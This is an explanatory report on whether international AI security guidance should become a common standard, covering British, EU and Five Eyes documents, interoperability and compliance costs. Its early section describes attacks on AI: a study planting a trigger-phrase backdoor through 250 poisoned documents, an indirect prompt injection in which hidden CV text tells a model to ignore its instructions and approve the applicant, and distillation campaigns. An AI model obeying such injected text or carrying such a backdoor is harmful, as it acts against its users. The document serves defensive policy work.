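# International standards for AI security: the case for them and the effect of cooperation on interoperability

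## What is AI security guidance, and what would standardising it mean?

AI security is a young branch of cybersecurity that protects AI models and systems, and the data and software they depend on, from attack. Government departments and cybersecurity agencies in many countries have published guidance on the subject, much of it since 2023. This guidance is voluntary, and nobody certifies those who follow it.

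Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed to go further in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which opened in 2024. It planned to write a voluntary code and then take it to a standards body as the basis for a global standard. A standard is a document of requirements or advice that a recognised standards body agrees by a set procedure and publishes. The plan raises the questions of whether the world's AI security advice should become one standard and whether cooperation between countries makes systems, rules and security checks work across borders.

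AI also helps people attack and defend other computers, but that is a separate matter. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, distinguishes the security of AI itself from the use of AI in cyber defence and from its malicious use. The study describes a narrow sense of AI security, which is the protection of AI components and their data, and a broad sense that includes data quality, human oversight and explainability. DSIT limited its proposal to attacks on AI and left wider safety questions to other parts of government.

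### Attacks on AI systems

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to skew its spam filter, so that their later malicious messages would get through. This was possible because the filter kept learning from the mail it received. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list the attack as one of the few documented cases outside the laboratory in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

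Poisoning may take very little material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to train 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The researchers added documents to the training text that each contained an ordinary opening followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and normal text otherwise. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any model size. The planted behaviour was harmless, and the researchers do not know whether so few documents would work on larger models or for more damaging behaviour, such as planting flaws in computer code.

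A programmer can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but a model trained on poisoned data has no such lines to correct. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, tells developers to record where their public training data came from, on the expectation that they will discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

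Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, to make the system act against its user's wishes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

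David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate as data so that the database engine never runs it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It takes in one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), regardless of who wrote the preceding words. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever completely fix the vulnerability in language models, and advises developers to limit the damage instead, for example by withholding powerful tools from a system while it processes emails from strangers.

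Someone can steal a model by copying its files from a server, which is an ordinary break-in that ordinary security covers. A competitor can also copy much of what a model does by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that three US agencies later made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied these accusations and said the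 US had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

Distillation is hard to stop with the usual security tools. The operators described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) extracted the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with it, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. A distiller logs in like a customer, and any single request may look harmless, so the campaign can be detected only from the pattern across hundreds of accounts.

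Ordinary software security still matters for AI. A chatbot runs on servers that need passwords, updates and backups. Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management, already reduce some of the risks if someone explains how to apply them to AI. Vassilev and colleagues stress that machine learning also opens routes of attack that traditional software does not have, because it is statistical and depends on data. These positions are compatible, and DSIT expected organisations that took up its AI code to follow its general codes on software and cyber governance as well.

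### Who writes the documents

National cybersecurity agencies, such as Britain's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), help defend their countries' networks and publish security advice for others. In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development with partner agencies. According to DSIT, agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines.

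NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurements, tests and technical guides, but does not regulate companies. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their "guidance" is voluntary and has no force of law.

A standards body needs its participants to agree, whereas a government agency can decide by itself what to publish. ETSI's *ICT Standardisation Landscape* describes formal standardisation as a process generally open to any individual or organisation, which ends in consensus among manufacturers, consumers, regulators and other interested parties.

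Three such bodies matter most for AI security:

- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has companies as direct members. Its technical committee on securing AI wrote EN 304 223.
- CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations that usually act together, work through national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. SBS's *How are standards drafted*, from a European association for small businesses, explains the contrast with ETSI's direct membership.
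- ISO and the IEC work worldwide, also through national members, and publish jointly on information technology under the label ISO/IEC. One of their committees handles security and another handles AI. Under standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can take over ISO and IEC texts as European standards.

Reaching consensus on a standard can take years. In 2022, ISO/IEC began work on standard 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a practitioner's blog post. The catalogue entry in *Cybersecurity* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, dates the final draft to June 2026.

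### From advice to law

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct quotation. "Shall" does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. DSIT's proposed code was voluntary, but it used "shall" throughout and defined it as a requirement of the code. A company that skips a "shall" can no longer claim to follow the document, but it faces no other consequence unless a law or contract imposes one.

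The table sets out the European route from advice to law, where the steps are most distinct.

| Document | Who agrees it | Wording | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The agency or agencies that sign it | Usually "should" | Nobody |
| Technical specification | The standards body's technical committee | "Shall" and "should" | Nobody, unless a customer or contract demands it |
| European Standard | Countries, by weighted vote | "Shall" and "should" | The same, though countries must adopt the text |
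| Harmonised standard | Countries, after a request from the European Commission, which then cites the text | "Shall" and "should" | Whoever the related law appoints |
| Law | Legislators | Binding duties | Regulators, with penalties |

An ETSI technical committee can adopt a specification itself, but a European Standard needs a vote of countries. ETSI's *Standards making process* sets the threshold at 71% of the weighted votes. ETSI published its document on AI security as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to give it national status and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but companies do not have to follow it. ETSI also has a companion specification on how to assess a system against the standard, and this assessment is voluntary too.

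A harmonised standard has legal weight. The Commission requests it to fill in the technical detail of a law, and once the Commission has cited the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, following it creates a presumption of compliance with the legal requirements it covers. A company may take another route, but then has to show that the route meets the law. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft of this type of standard, and a draft creates no presumption of compliance. The committee sent it to members for comment in May 2026 as prEN 18282, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), links it to the AI Act.

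Governments can also skip steps or stop halfway. Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later used it as the basis for mandatory requirements imposed through an Act of Parliament. Much AI security advice is still in the top row of the table.

### One chatbot in three countries

DSIT wrote that standards made by consensus "promote global interoperability". Interoperability can be technical (systems work together), regulatory (one country accepts evidence prepared for another), or operational (defenders can share and use each other's information). A company that sold one customer-service chatbot to shops in Britain, Germany and the United States would need all three.

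Technical interoperability concerns the product itself. The chatbot has to connect to each shop's order system, and each shop's monitoring software has to read the chatbot's logs. The shops may also want to confirm that the model they received is the one the company sent, which they can do by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Common security requirements do not guarantee technical interoperability. EN 304 223 requires developers to publish hashes and operators to keep logs, but it prescribes neither a hash algorithm nor a log format, so three shops could all comply and still each need a different connector.

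Regulatory interoperability concerns paperwork and testing. Suppose the company pays a German laboratory to test the chatbot against poisoning and prompt injection. Unless British and American authorities or customers accept the laboratory's report, the company pays for much the same tests three times, even where the three countries ask for the same protections.

Operational interoperability matters after the sale. If a fraudster hides instructions in a complaint to the British shop and the chatbot starts approving refunds it should refuse, defenders in Germany and the United States can use a warning only if they can recognise the attack from its description. Shared catalogues help them do this. NIST's taxonomy assigns indirect prompt injection the code NISTAML.015, and many defenders use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. The US agencies described the Chinese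 distillation campaigns in ATLAS terms, but Help Net Security notes that ATLAS didn't cover some of the methods, including the use of grey-market resellers that hid where requests came from. A common vocabulary needs regular additions to stay useful, but defenders can share one without adopting common rules.

### How closely rules can align

Countries can align their AI security rules to four degrees, and the question "should it be standardised?" has a different answer for each.

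Identical rules are the closest degree of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC members must give a finished European Standard national status "without any alteration", so the chatbot company would read the same text in Britain and Germany. The United States is outside that arrangement, and would have to adopt the text by choice or agree on one through ISO/IEC. Whether identical rules help depends on how good the text is and how long it stays current. A good text spares everyone duplicate work, but a bad or outdated one is wrong everywhere until countries agree on a replacement.

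Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results, certificates or labels, even though their underlying rules may differ. It depends on trust in foreign laboratories and inspectors, so the case for it can be strong between close partners and weak between rivals. Identical rules do not guarantee mutual recognition. Britain and Germany, for example, could adopt the same standard and still refuse each other's certificates.

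A mapping is a table that shows which requirements in one document correspond to which in another. Mappings are easy to make and need no treaty, so there is little reason not to make them. ETSI goes some way towards one by listing related publications from NIST, the NCSC and others under most of the principles in EN 304 223. Documents divide the subject differently, however, which complicates mapping. NIST's taxonomy classes model extraction, the use of queries to work out a model's structure and parameters, as a breach of privacy. EN 304 223 covers this kind of reverse engineering under infrastructure security, through limits on how fast outsiders can query a model. A mapping can connect the two entries, but it does not oblige an American customer to accept evidence that a company prepared for a European one.

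Shared principles alone are the loosest degree of standardisation. Countries agree, for example, that developers should build security in from the design stage, and each then writes its own rules. Agencies from 18 countries agreed on principles of this kind in 2023. Such agreements are easy to reach because they commit the signatories to little, but for the same reason they would change little for the chatbot company, which would still have to read three sets of rules and pay for three sets of tests.

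## Why would countries want a common standard?

Agencies from 18 countries had already endorsed shared principles when DSIT proposed a global standard in 2024. The department wanted agreement on baseline requirements, which would be more specific than the principles and set out the minimum security measures that every AI system in scope should have. It argued that the risks to AI cross borders, that many buyers do not know what security to ask a supplier for, and that standards bodies had so far paid little attention to baseline security for AI.

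Others make a similar case about cybersecurity rules in general. In 2025, more than 50 chief information security officers, the executives who run security at large companies, signed an open letter to the members of the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to Microsoft's *Why international alignment of cybersecurity regulations needs to be a priority*, the signatories complained that diverging rules make it hard to apply the same security measures everywhere. The letter, *International cybersecurity regulatory alignment*, proposes reciprocity agreements, international standards, and audits that a company can reuse with several regulators. The letter helped prompt the OECD's *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations*, a 2026 report on what happens when countries regulate the same risk differently.

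These sources are not independent. Microsoft signed the letter and also supported the work behind *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (Evans and Noro, 2026), which reaches similar conclusions. Companies that sell in many countries have the most to gain from having fewer sets of rules to follow.

### The same suppliers serve many countries

AI products in many countries depend on models and cloud computing from a handful of companies. A fault or break-in at one of these companies can harm customers anywhere, so each government has an interest in the security of suppliers it may not be able to regulate. A common minimum security standard is one way to protect that interest.

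DSIT made this argument briefly, and British financial authorities have since described the mechanism in more detail. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record a workshop's concern that institutions using the same or similar models, even from different vendors, could make the same errors and spread flaws quickly. In February 2026, according to the Bank's minutes, members discussed how little control firms have over vendors' changes to their products, which often come at short notice. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that "common weaknesses in widely used models" could affect the whole financial system. UK Finance, the banking trade body, notes that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

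All of this concerns British finance and mostly describes what could happen. The evidence on actual breaches is broader but less specific to AI. Evans and Noro cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the share of breaches involving a third party rose from 15% to 30%. That count includes breaches through flaws in ordinary software and stolen partner logins. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, adds that attackers use what they learn in one part of the world in another.

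Countries that share a risk do not always need a common standard. A supplier that ships one model worldwide may build it to the strictest rules among its large markets, so one country's law benefits every customer. The argument for a common standard is stronger where suppliers can vary their protections by market, for example by monitoring accounts closely only where the law requires it. It is also stronger for countries whose markets are too small to influence a supplier on their own.

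A common standard can also spread a mistake as widely as a common model can, because every company that works only to the standard is open to any attack its drafters overlooked. The risk is greater in a fast-moving field. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, calls the speed of the technology the main challenge for standard-setting, because AI capabilities shift significantly every few months and researchers keep finding new ways to attack models. ISO/IEC's standard on security threats to AI took from 2022 to 2026 to reach its final draft. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) says that standards for quantum technology, another immature field, may also embed premature choices. In 2024 there was little experience to draw on for AI either. A risk assessment for DSIT collected 22 attacks on AI systems, but only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations.

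The best reply is to write a standard that is designed to change. *Governing the Rule Space* recommends starting with vocabularies, measurement methods and modular interfaces, and adding stricter requirements as use and risk grow. It also recommends review clauses and sunset clauses, under which a text lapses unless renewed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that a standard should include guidance on handling threats that its requirements do not yet cover.

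A review clause works better for some requirements than for others, since it helps only if the committee acts on it in time. Much of DSIT's draft code would go out of date slowly, including its requirements to know where models and data are, to be able to restore a system to a known good state, and to test before release. A list of approved defences against prompt injection could be out of date within months. The danger of locking in a bad choice is therefore a better reason to keep an international baseline short than to have none.

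### What a buyer means by "secure"

Buyers can rarely inspect a model, so they have to rely on the supplier's description of it. That description helps only if both sides mean the same thing by "secure". DSIT's evidence that buyers lack this shared understanding came from a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of the businesses surveyed, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security requirements into their products, 39% said no and 33% did not know.

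DSIT concluded that a code and a standard would give cybersecurity and certification firms something to test products against, and would let suppliers compete on security. It held back from creating a certification scheme, partly because it wanted international support for the baseline requirements first.

A purely British code could give British buyers the checklist that the survey shows they lack. An international code is needed when the supplier and the buyer are in different countries. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that terms such as "AI agent" and "agentic system" differ in meaning between laws and standards. A chatbot that can issue refunds might count as an agent in one country and as ordinary software in another, and so face different tests. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* that the same system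 can also be classed as low-risk in one jurisdiction and high-risk in another.

Ordinary cybersecurity has the same problem. In March 2026, Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, held a dialogue on cyber regulation with DSIT. Its report, *Enhancing international cooperation on cyber regulation* (2026), gives the example of "incident reporting", a phrase that many countries' rules use although they define an incident differently. The report recommends a common taxonomy from which governments could take definitions when they write their rules. It is the rapporteur's own reading of the discussion and does not bind the participants.

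Gekker and colleagues argue that without standards, organisations have no common basis for deciding what "secure" means for an AI agent, which can run code and handle sensitive data on its own. They asked experts from industry, government and civil society to score possible priorities for AI security. Setting standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and a standard taxonomy ranked ninth, but neither reached the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits, and they disclose that new standards could expand its market.

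The British technology trade association techUK (2024) told DSIT that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards for AI, then look for gaps, and to align more closely with other countries.

Another objection is that countries can agree on outcomes and leave the wording to each government. They could agree, for example, that nobody should be able to trick a shop's chatbot into approving a refund. The Wilton Park report partly favours this approach, recommending that cyber regulation be "largely or entirely outcomes-based". Agreeing on outcomes also leaves companies free to change their defences as attacks change.

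Shared outcomes are hard to audit. Developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so an auditor cannot confirm that a chatbot is immune. The auditor has to decide which attacks to try, how many times, and what failure rate to accept, and two auditors assessing the same outcome could reach opposite verdicts. The OECD notes that countries may interpret even a shared standard differently when it is not binding. Gekker and colleagues warn that ambiguous wording leads to inconsistent readings between teams inside one company, and recommend measurable controls instead of phrases such as "adequately protect". Shared outcomes may therefore be enough for governments that want to align their policies, but a test report is hard to use abroad without a shared test method.

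Such methods and formats can spread without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules. They propose a similar file for AI systems that would record bias, energy use and the origin of data, with optional fields for checks against data poisoning.

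### Would countries compete to lower their requirements?

The OECD warns that differing rules may encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which companies put their data hosting or product development wherever the rules are loosest. Governments that want the business might then loosen their own rules, and companies that had invested in security would be at a disadvantage. A common minimum is supposed to stop this "race to the bottom". The OECD presents the race as a possibility, and adds that better security might instead give a company a competitive advantage.

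Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on whether such races occur in labour regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. A race requires companies to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both conditions hold only rarely. More often, local political pressures produce a patchwork of rules. Where rules do converge, the cause is usually deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

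*The Race to the Middle*, a law review article about American states, argues that states tend to adopt mainstream rules. Companies like rules they already know, rules are more useful when they fit with those of other states, and mainstream rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention. The first two pressures have close equivalents between countries, but the third does not.

The number and variety of cybersecurity rules worldwide have also increased markedly since 2013, according to the OECD, which counts more than 120 EU laws and proposals since 2020 that contain cybersecurity provisions. It cites research suggesting that companies may shift services towards EU countries that apply common rules more permissively. Even if companies do move, that would not show that any government weakened its rules to attract them.

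Defenders of the argument can answer that AI may differ from the fields that Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed. A developer can serve customers in a country without opening an office there, and many governments are eager to attract AI companies. DSIT checked whether each of its policy options would restrict AI products or create barriers to entry. A race might also take the form of lax enforcement or a law that never passes, which a count of rules would miss. These points make a race plausible for AI security, but none of them is an example of one. If a race did begin, a voluntary standard could not stop a government from lowering its legal requirements, so countries would need a binding minimum.

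Differences between countries can also be useful. Suppose one country requires independent tests before a company sells an AI system, while another relies on monitoring afterwards. Other governments could see which approach prevents more attacks and copy it, which Carruthers and Lamoreaux found governments often do. If every country adopted the same text at once, there would be no approaches to compare. The OECD also accepts that differing rules often reflect legitimate domestic priorities, such as the kinds of attack a country faces and the level of risk it accepts.

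But governments can learn from each other's rules only if they can compare the results. If one country counts every attempted prompt injection as an incident and another counts only those that cause a loss, comparing their figures reveals little about whose rules work better. The OECD finds that the lack of common definitions already makes incident data harder to compare between countries. It also attributes much of the current variation in rules to hurried responses to crises, unsynchronised legislative calendars and regulators with overlapping mandates. Variation that arises this way is a poor test of which rules work. Countries could learn more if they shared definitions and measurements and deliberately varied their requirements. This is a much stronger argument for common definitions than for identical rules.

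### The cost of many rulebooks

Reading a rulebook takes about as much work for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. The OECD observes that small organisations often have the same obligations as large ones but no dedicated compliance staff. Evans and Noro note that small digital businesses now serve customers in many countries without an office in any of them, so they may face foreign rules early in their growth.

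Overlapping documents cause duplicate work even for a company that operates in only one country. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes organisations in which the security team follows an ISO/IEC standard, the risk team follows a NIST framework and the lawyers interpret the EU's AI Act, each with its own inventory of AI systems and its own reports. In a small firm, one person may do all three jobs. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of more than 150 technology companies, argues in its statement *Advancing international alignment in cybersecurity regulation to strengthen collective resilience* that duplicate compliance takes scarce specialists away from defending systems.

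Surveys have estimated the burden of ordinary cybersecurity rules, but a hypothetical example shows more clearly how a common standard would save money on AI security. A firm sells an AI product in five countries, and a security assessment costs £100,000 in each. The firm pays £500,000 if every country requires its own assessment, but only £100,000 if all five accept the same one.

Now suppose that 80% of the requirements are the same in all five countries. The figure is a target for cyber regulation in general, taken from the report of the Wilton Park dialogue. The report proposes a "menu" of requirements from which governments would choose, aiming for about 80% to be similar and no more than a fifth in any country to be new to companies. Nobody has measured such an overlap for AI security. The firm pays for one full assessment and four supplements covering the remaining 20% in each of the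 other countries. The total is £100,000 + (4 × £20,000) = £180,000, a saving of 64%.

A firm that sells in *n* countries pays *c* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)] in total, where *c* is the cost of a full assessment and *s* is the overlap. The table shows how the five-country total changes with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Five separate assessments | £500,000 |
| 80% overlap, and all four other countries accept the first assessment | £180,000 |
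| The same, with a fixed charge of £20,000 added to each supplement | £260,000 |
| 50% overlap, and all four accept it | £300,000 |
| 80% overlap, but only two of the four accept it | £340,000 |
| 80% overlap, and none accepts it | £500,000 |

The saving depends at least as much on acceptance as on common wording. A firm saves more with half the requirements in common and acceptance in all four countries than with 80% in common and acceptance in only two. The £180,000 figure is also based on the assumptions that cost rises in step with the number of requirements, that the same evidence can satisfy "similar" requirements, and that the shared standard is no more demanding than the rules it replaces. It leaves out the cost of changing the product where two countries' requirements conflict.

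The same saving matters far more to a small company. For a firm with annual sales of £2 million, the cost of the assessments falls from 25% of sales to 9%. A company with sales of £2 billion would barely notice the difference. AI tools may reduce the saving from a common standard by making duplicate paperwork cheaper. The Wilton Park report suggests using them for this, but notes that they cannot resolve conflicting requirements. Companies would also still have to pay for a second laboratory test.

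A common standard can also hurt small firms. *Governing the Rule Space* notes that certification adds fixed costs, which weigh most on companies with few sales to spread them over. A firm that sells only at home saves nothing and may face heavier requirements than before. Wasi and colleagues warn that large incumbents can capture a standard, for instance by tying it to their proprietary tools, and so shut out small firms and companies from poorer countries. They propose an open drafting process, free reference implementations (working examples that others can copy) and public help with the cost of compliance. These measures could keep a standard affordable, but they would need funding.

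Regulators in small states face a similar problem. The OECD notes that authorities must compete with private employers for specialists to administer their own bespoke rules. A government with only a few specialists could adopt an international standard and assign them to supervision. It could still keep some control, since the Wilton Park menu would leave room for national additions, and Evans and Noro favour mutual recognition partly because it lets each country keep its own rules. However, helping to draft a standard also requires specialists. A small state that adopts one without helping to write it saves the work of making rules but gives up most of its say over their content.

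## What have national cybersecurity agencies agreed on together?

Joint guidance is a document that cybersecurity agencies from several countries issue under all their names. It needs no formal vote among countries. An agency can join by adding its name to a text that a partner has mostly written, a practice agencies call "co-sealing".

Britain's NCSC published the first widely signed guidance on AI security from national agencies, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, on 27 November 2023, a few weeks after Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the agency worked with CISA, industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries, including some from every G7 member. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists Amazon, Google,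 IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among the contributors, so some of the companies the advice covers helped prepare it.

### Twelve documents in three years

Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence in a partnership called the Five Eyes, publish together most often. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) led *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists only Five Eyes agencies as partners. In May 2025 the NSA also led guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* mentions ten recommendations, such as tracing where data came from and using digital signatures to confirm updates. These recommendations are voluntary,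 although the headline calls them standards.

The same five countries issued three more documents in 2026. In May they published guidance on AI agents. In June the heads of their agencies issued a call to action, which ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* describes as a message to business and government leaders. The call to action is mainly about attackers who use AI, and less about protecting AI systems. In October they published guidance, led by Canada, on the consumption of tokens, the units by which many AI suppliers charge.

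Agencies from a wider group of countries have signed other documents. CISA (2024) lists agencies from 11 countries behind *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian-led introduction for people who use AI. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gathered 19 countries for *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published for an AI summit in Paris. Germany and the Netherlands joined the Five Eyes in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water works.

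Two further documents deal with software bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on what such a list should contain for an AI system. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers all software, including AI software.

| Date | Title | Lead | Signatories | Countries | Intended reader |
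|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | Britain's NCSC, with CISA | 23 | 18: Five Eyes, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea | Providers of AI systems |
| Jan 2024 | Engaging with Artificial Intelligence | Australia | 15 | 11: Five Eyes, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden | Users of AI |
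| Apr 2024 | Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA | 7 | 5: Five Eyes | Organisations running AI that others built |
| Feb 2025 | Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach | France's ANSSI | 20 | 19: France, Britain, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea | Users, operators, developers and policymakers |
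| May 2025 | AI Data Security | NSA | NSA and partners | US, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and others | Organisations that train or operate AI |
| Dec 2025 | Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology | CISA and Australia | 9 | 7: Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Mar 2026 | AI and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations | Australia | 8 | 8: Five Eyes, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
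| May 2026 | Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | Six co-authors | 6 | 5: Five Eyes | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
| May 2026 | Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements | Germany and Italy, for the G7 | 7, with the European Commission | 7: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, US | Public and private organisations that build or use AI |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes call to action | Agency heads | 6 | 5: Five Eyes | Business and government leaders |
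| July 2026 | Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials | CISA | 18 | 14: Australia, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia, South Korea, US | Organisations that produce, buy or operate software |
| Oct 2026 | Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience | Canada | 5 | 5: Five Eyes | Organisations that use AI services |

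The table leaves out smaller collaborations. For example, the French and German agencies jointly wrote a guide to AI coding assistants in 2024, and ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* includes a 2025 paper on design principles for systems built on language models.

### How agencies write and sign a document

The supply-chain guidance of March 2026 began as an Australian publication, which seven foreign agencies then helped to revise and expand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes. The structure stayed largely the same, but the new version adds sections on quarantining outside data before use and on testing whether a model performs as expected. The partners had some influence on the content, but they started from a finished Australian text.

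The G7 group worked more like a standards committee. It published a general vision in June 2025, and its experts then settled the details by consensus between August 2025 and February 2026, under German and Italian leadership. They added some groups of items to the original outline and dropped others. The list came out in May 2026, less than a year after the vision. ISO/IEC has taken far longer over its standard on security threats to AI, although that standard covers a much larger subject.

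CISA also published a draft of its component list for public comment in August 2025, then revised it with 17 partner organisations before the final version appeared in July 2026.

Signing commits an agency to very little. The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) provides its information "as is", and the agencies accept no liability for losses except where the law requires it. The French-led paper has a similar disclaimer, which adds that the information is "only intended to contribute to discussions". The G7 group states that its minimum elements "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation".

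Agencies that sign joint guidance can still publish their own. France and Singapore both signed the 2023 guidelines, and in 2024 France published recommendations for generative AI and Singapore published guidelines on securing AI systems. Joint guidance can therefore add to the number of documents a company has to read, even when the documents agree.

An agency that signs joint guidance shows that it is willing to recommend the text to organisations in its own country. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), a Japanese law firm, read Japan's endorsement of the supply-chain guidance as a signal that AI security is now a shared international problem requiring coordinated standards and oversight. A signature on voluntary advice is weak evidence for that conclusion. Japan had also signed the 2023 guidelines, so its position may have changed less than the firm suggests.

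### What the agencies ask of developers and users

The 2023 guidelines are mainly for providers, a term that covers companies building on a model that someone else hosts. The text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, follows an AI system through four stages:

- In design, providers work out how someone might attack the system, weigh security when they choose a model, treat models from outside as untrusted code, and restrict the actions that the AI can trigger.
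- In development, they check their suppliers and record where their data came from. They also keep track of their models, data and prompts so that they can restore a known good version after an attack.
- In deployment, they protect the model against both theft of its files and copying through repeated queries. They test it before release, plan for incidents, and give customers good security logs at no extra charge.
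- In operation, they monitor the system, manage updates and share what they learn.

The agencies put most of the responsibility on providers because users often cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about it and advise them on how to use the product safely. Under this approach, the company selling a customer-service chatbot to shops in three countries would have duties both as a provider to the shops and as a user of the model it builds on.

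Much of the guidance describes what a careful organisation does. For example, providers release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking and red teaming (simulated attacks by friendly testers). The agencies set no pass mark, which makes the advice easy to apply to very different products, but an auditor could not use it to decide whether a chatbot had passed.

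The 2026 documents are more specific, and several are for buyers and users as well as developers. NCSC NZ's supply-chain guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, gives a key question for each risk, such as how a supplier makes sure that nobody has tampered with its training data. It also lists the matching codes from NIST's catalogue of attacks, including five for data poisoning. The agencies also link the guidance as a whole to an entry in MITRE ATLAS. Eight countries have endorsed this small mapping, which helps their defenders describe the same attack in the same terms.

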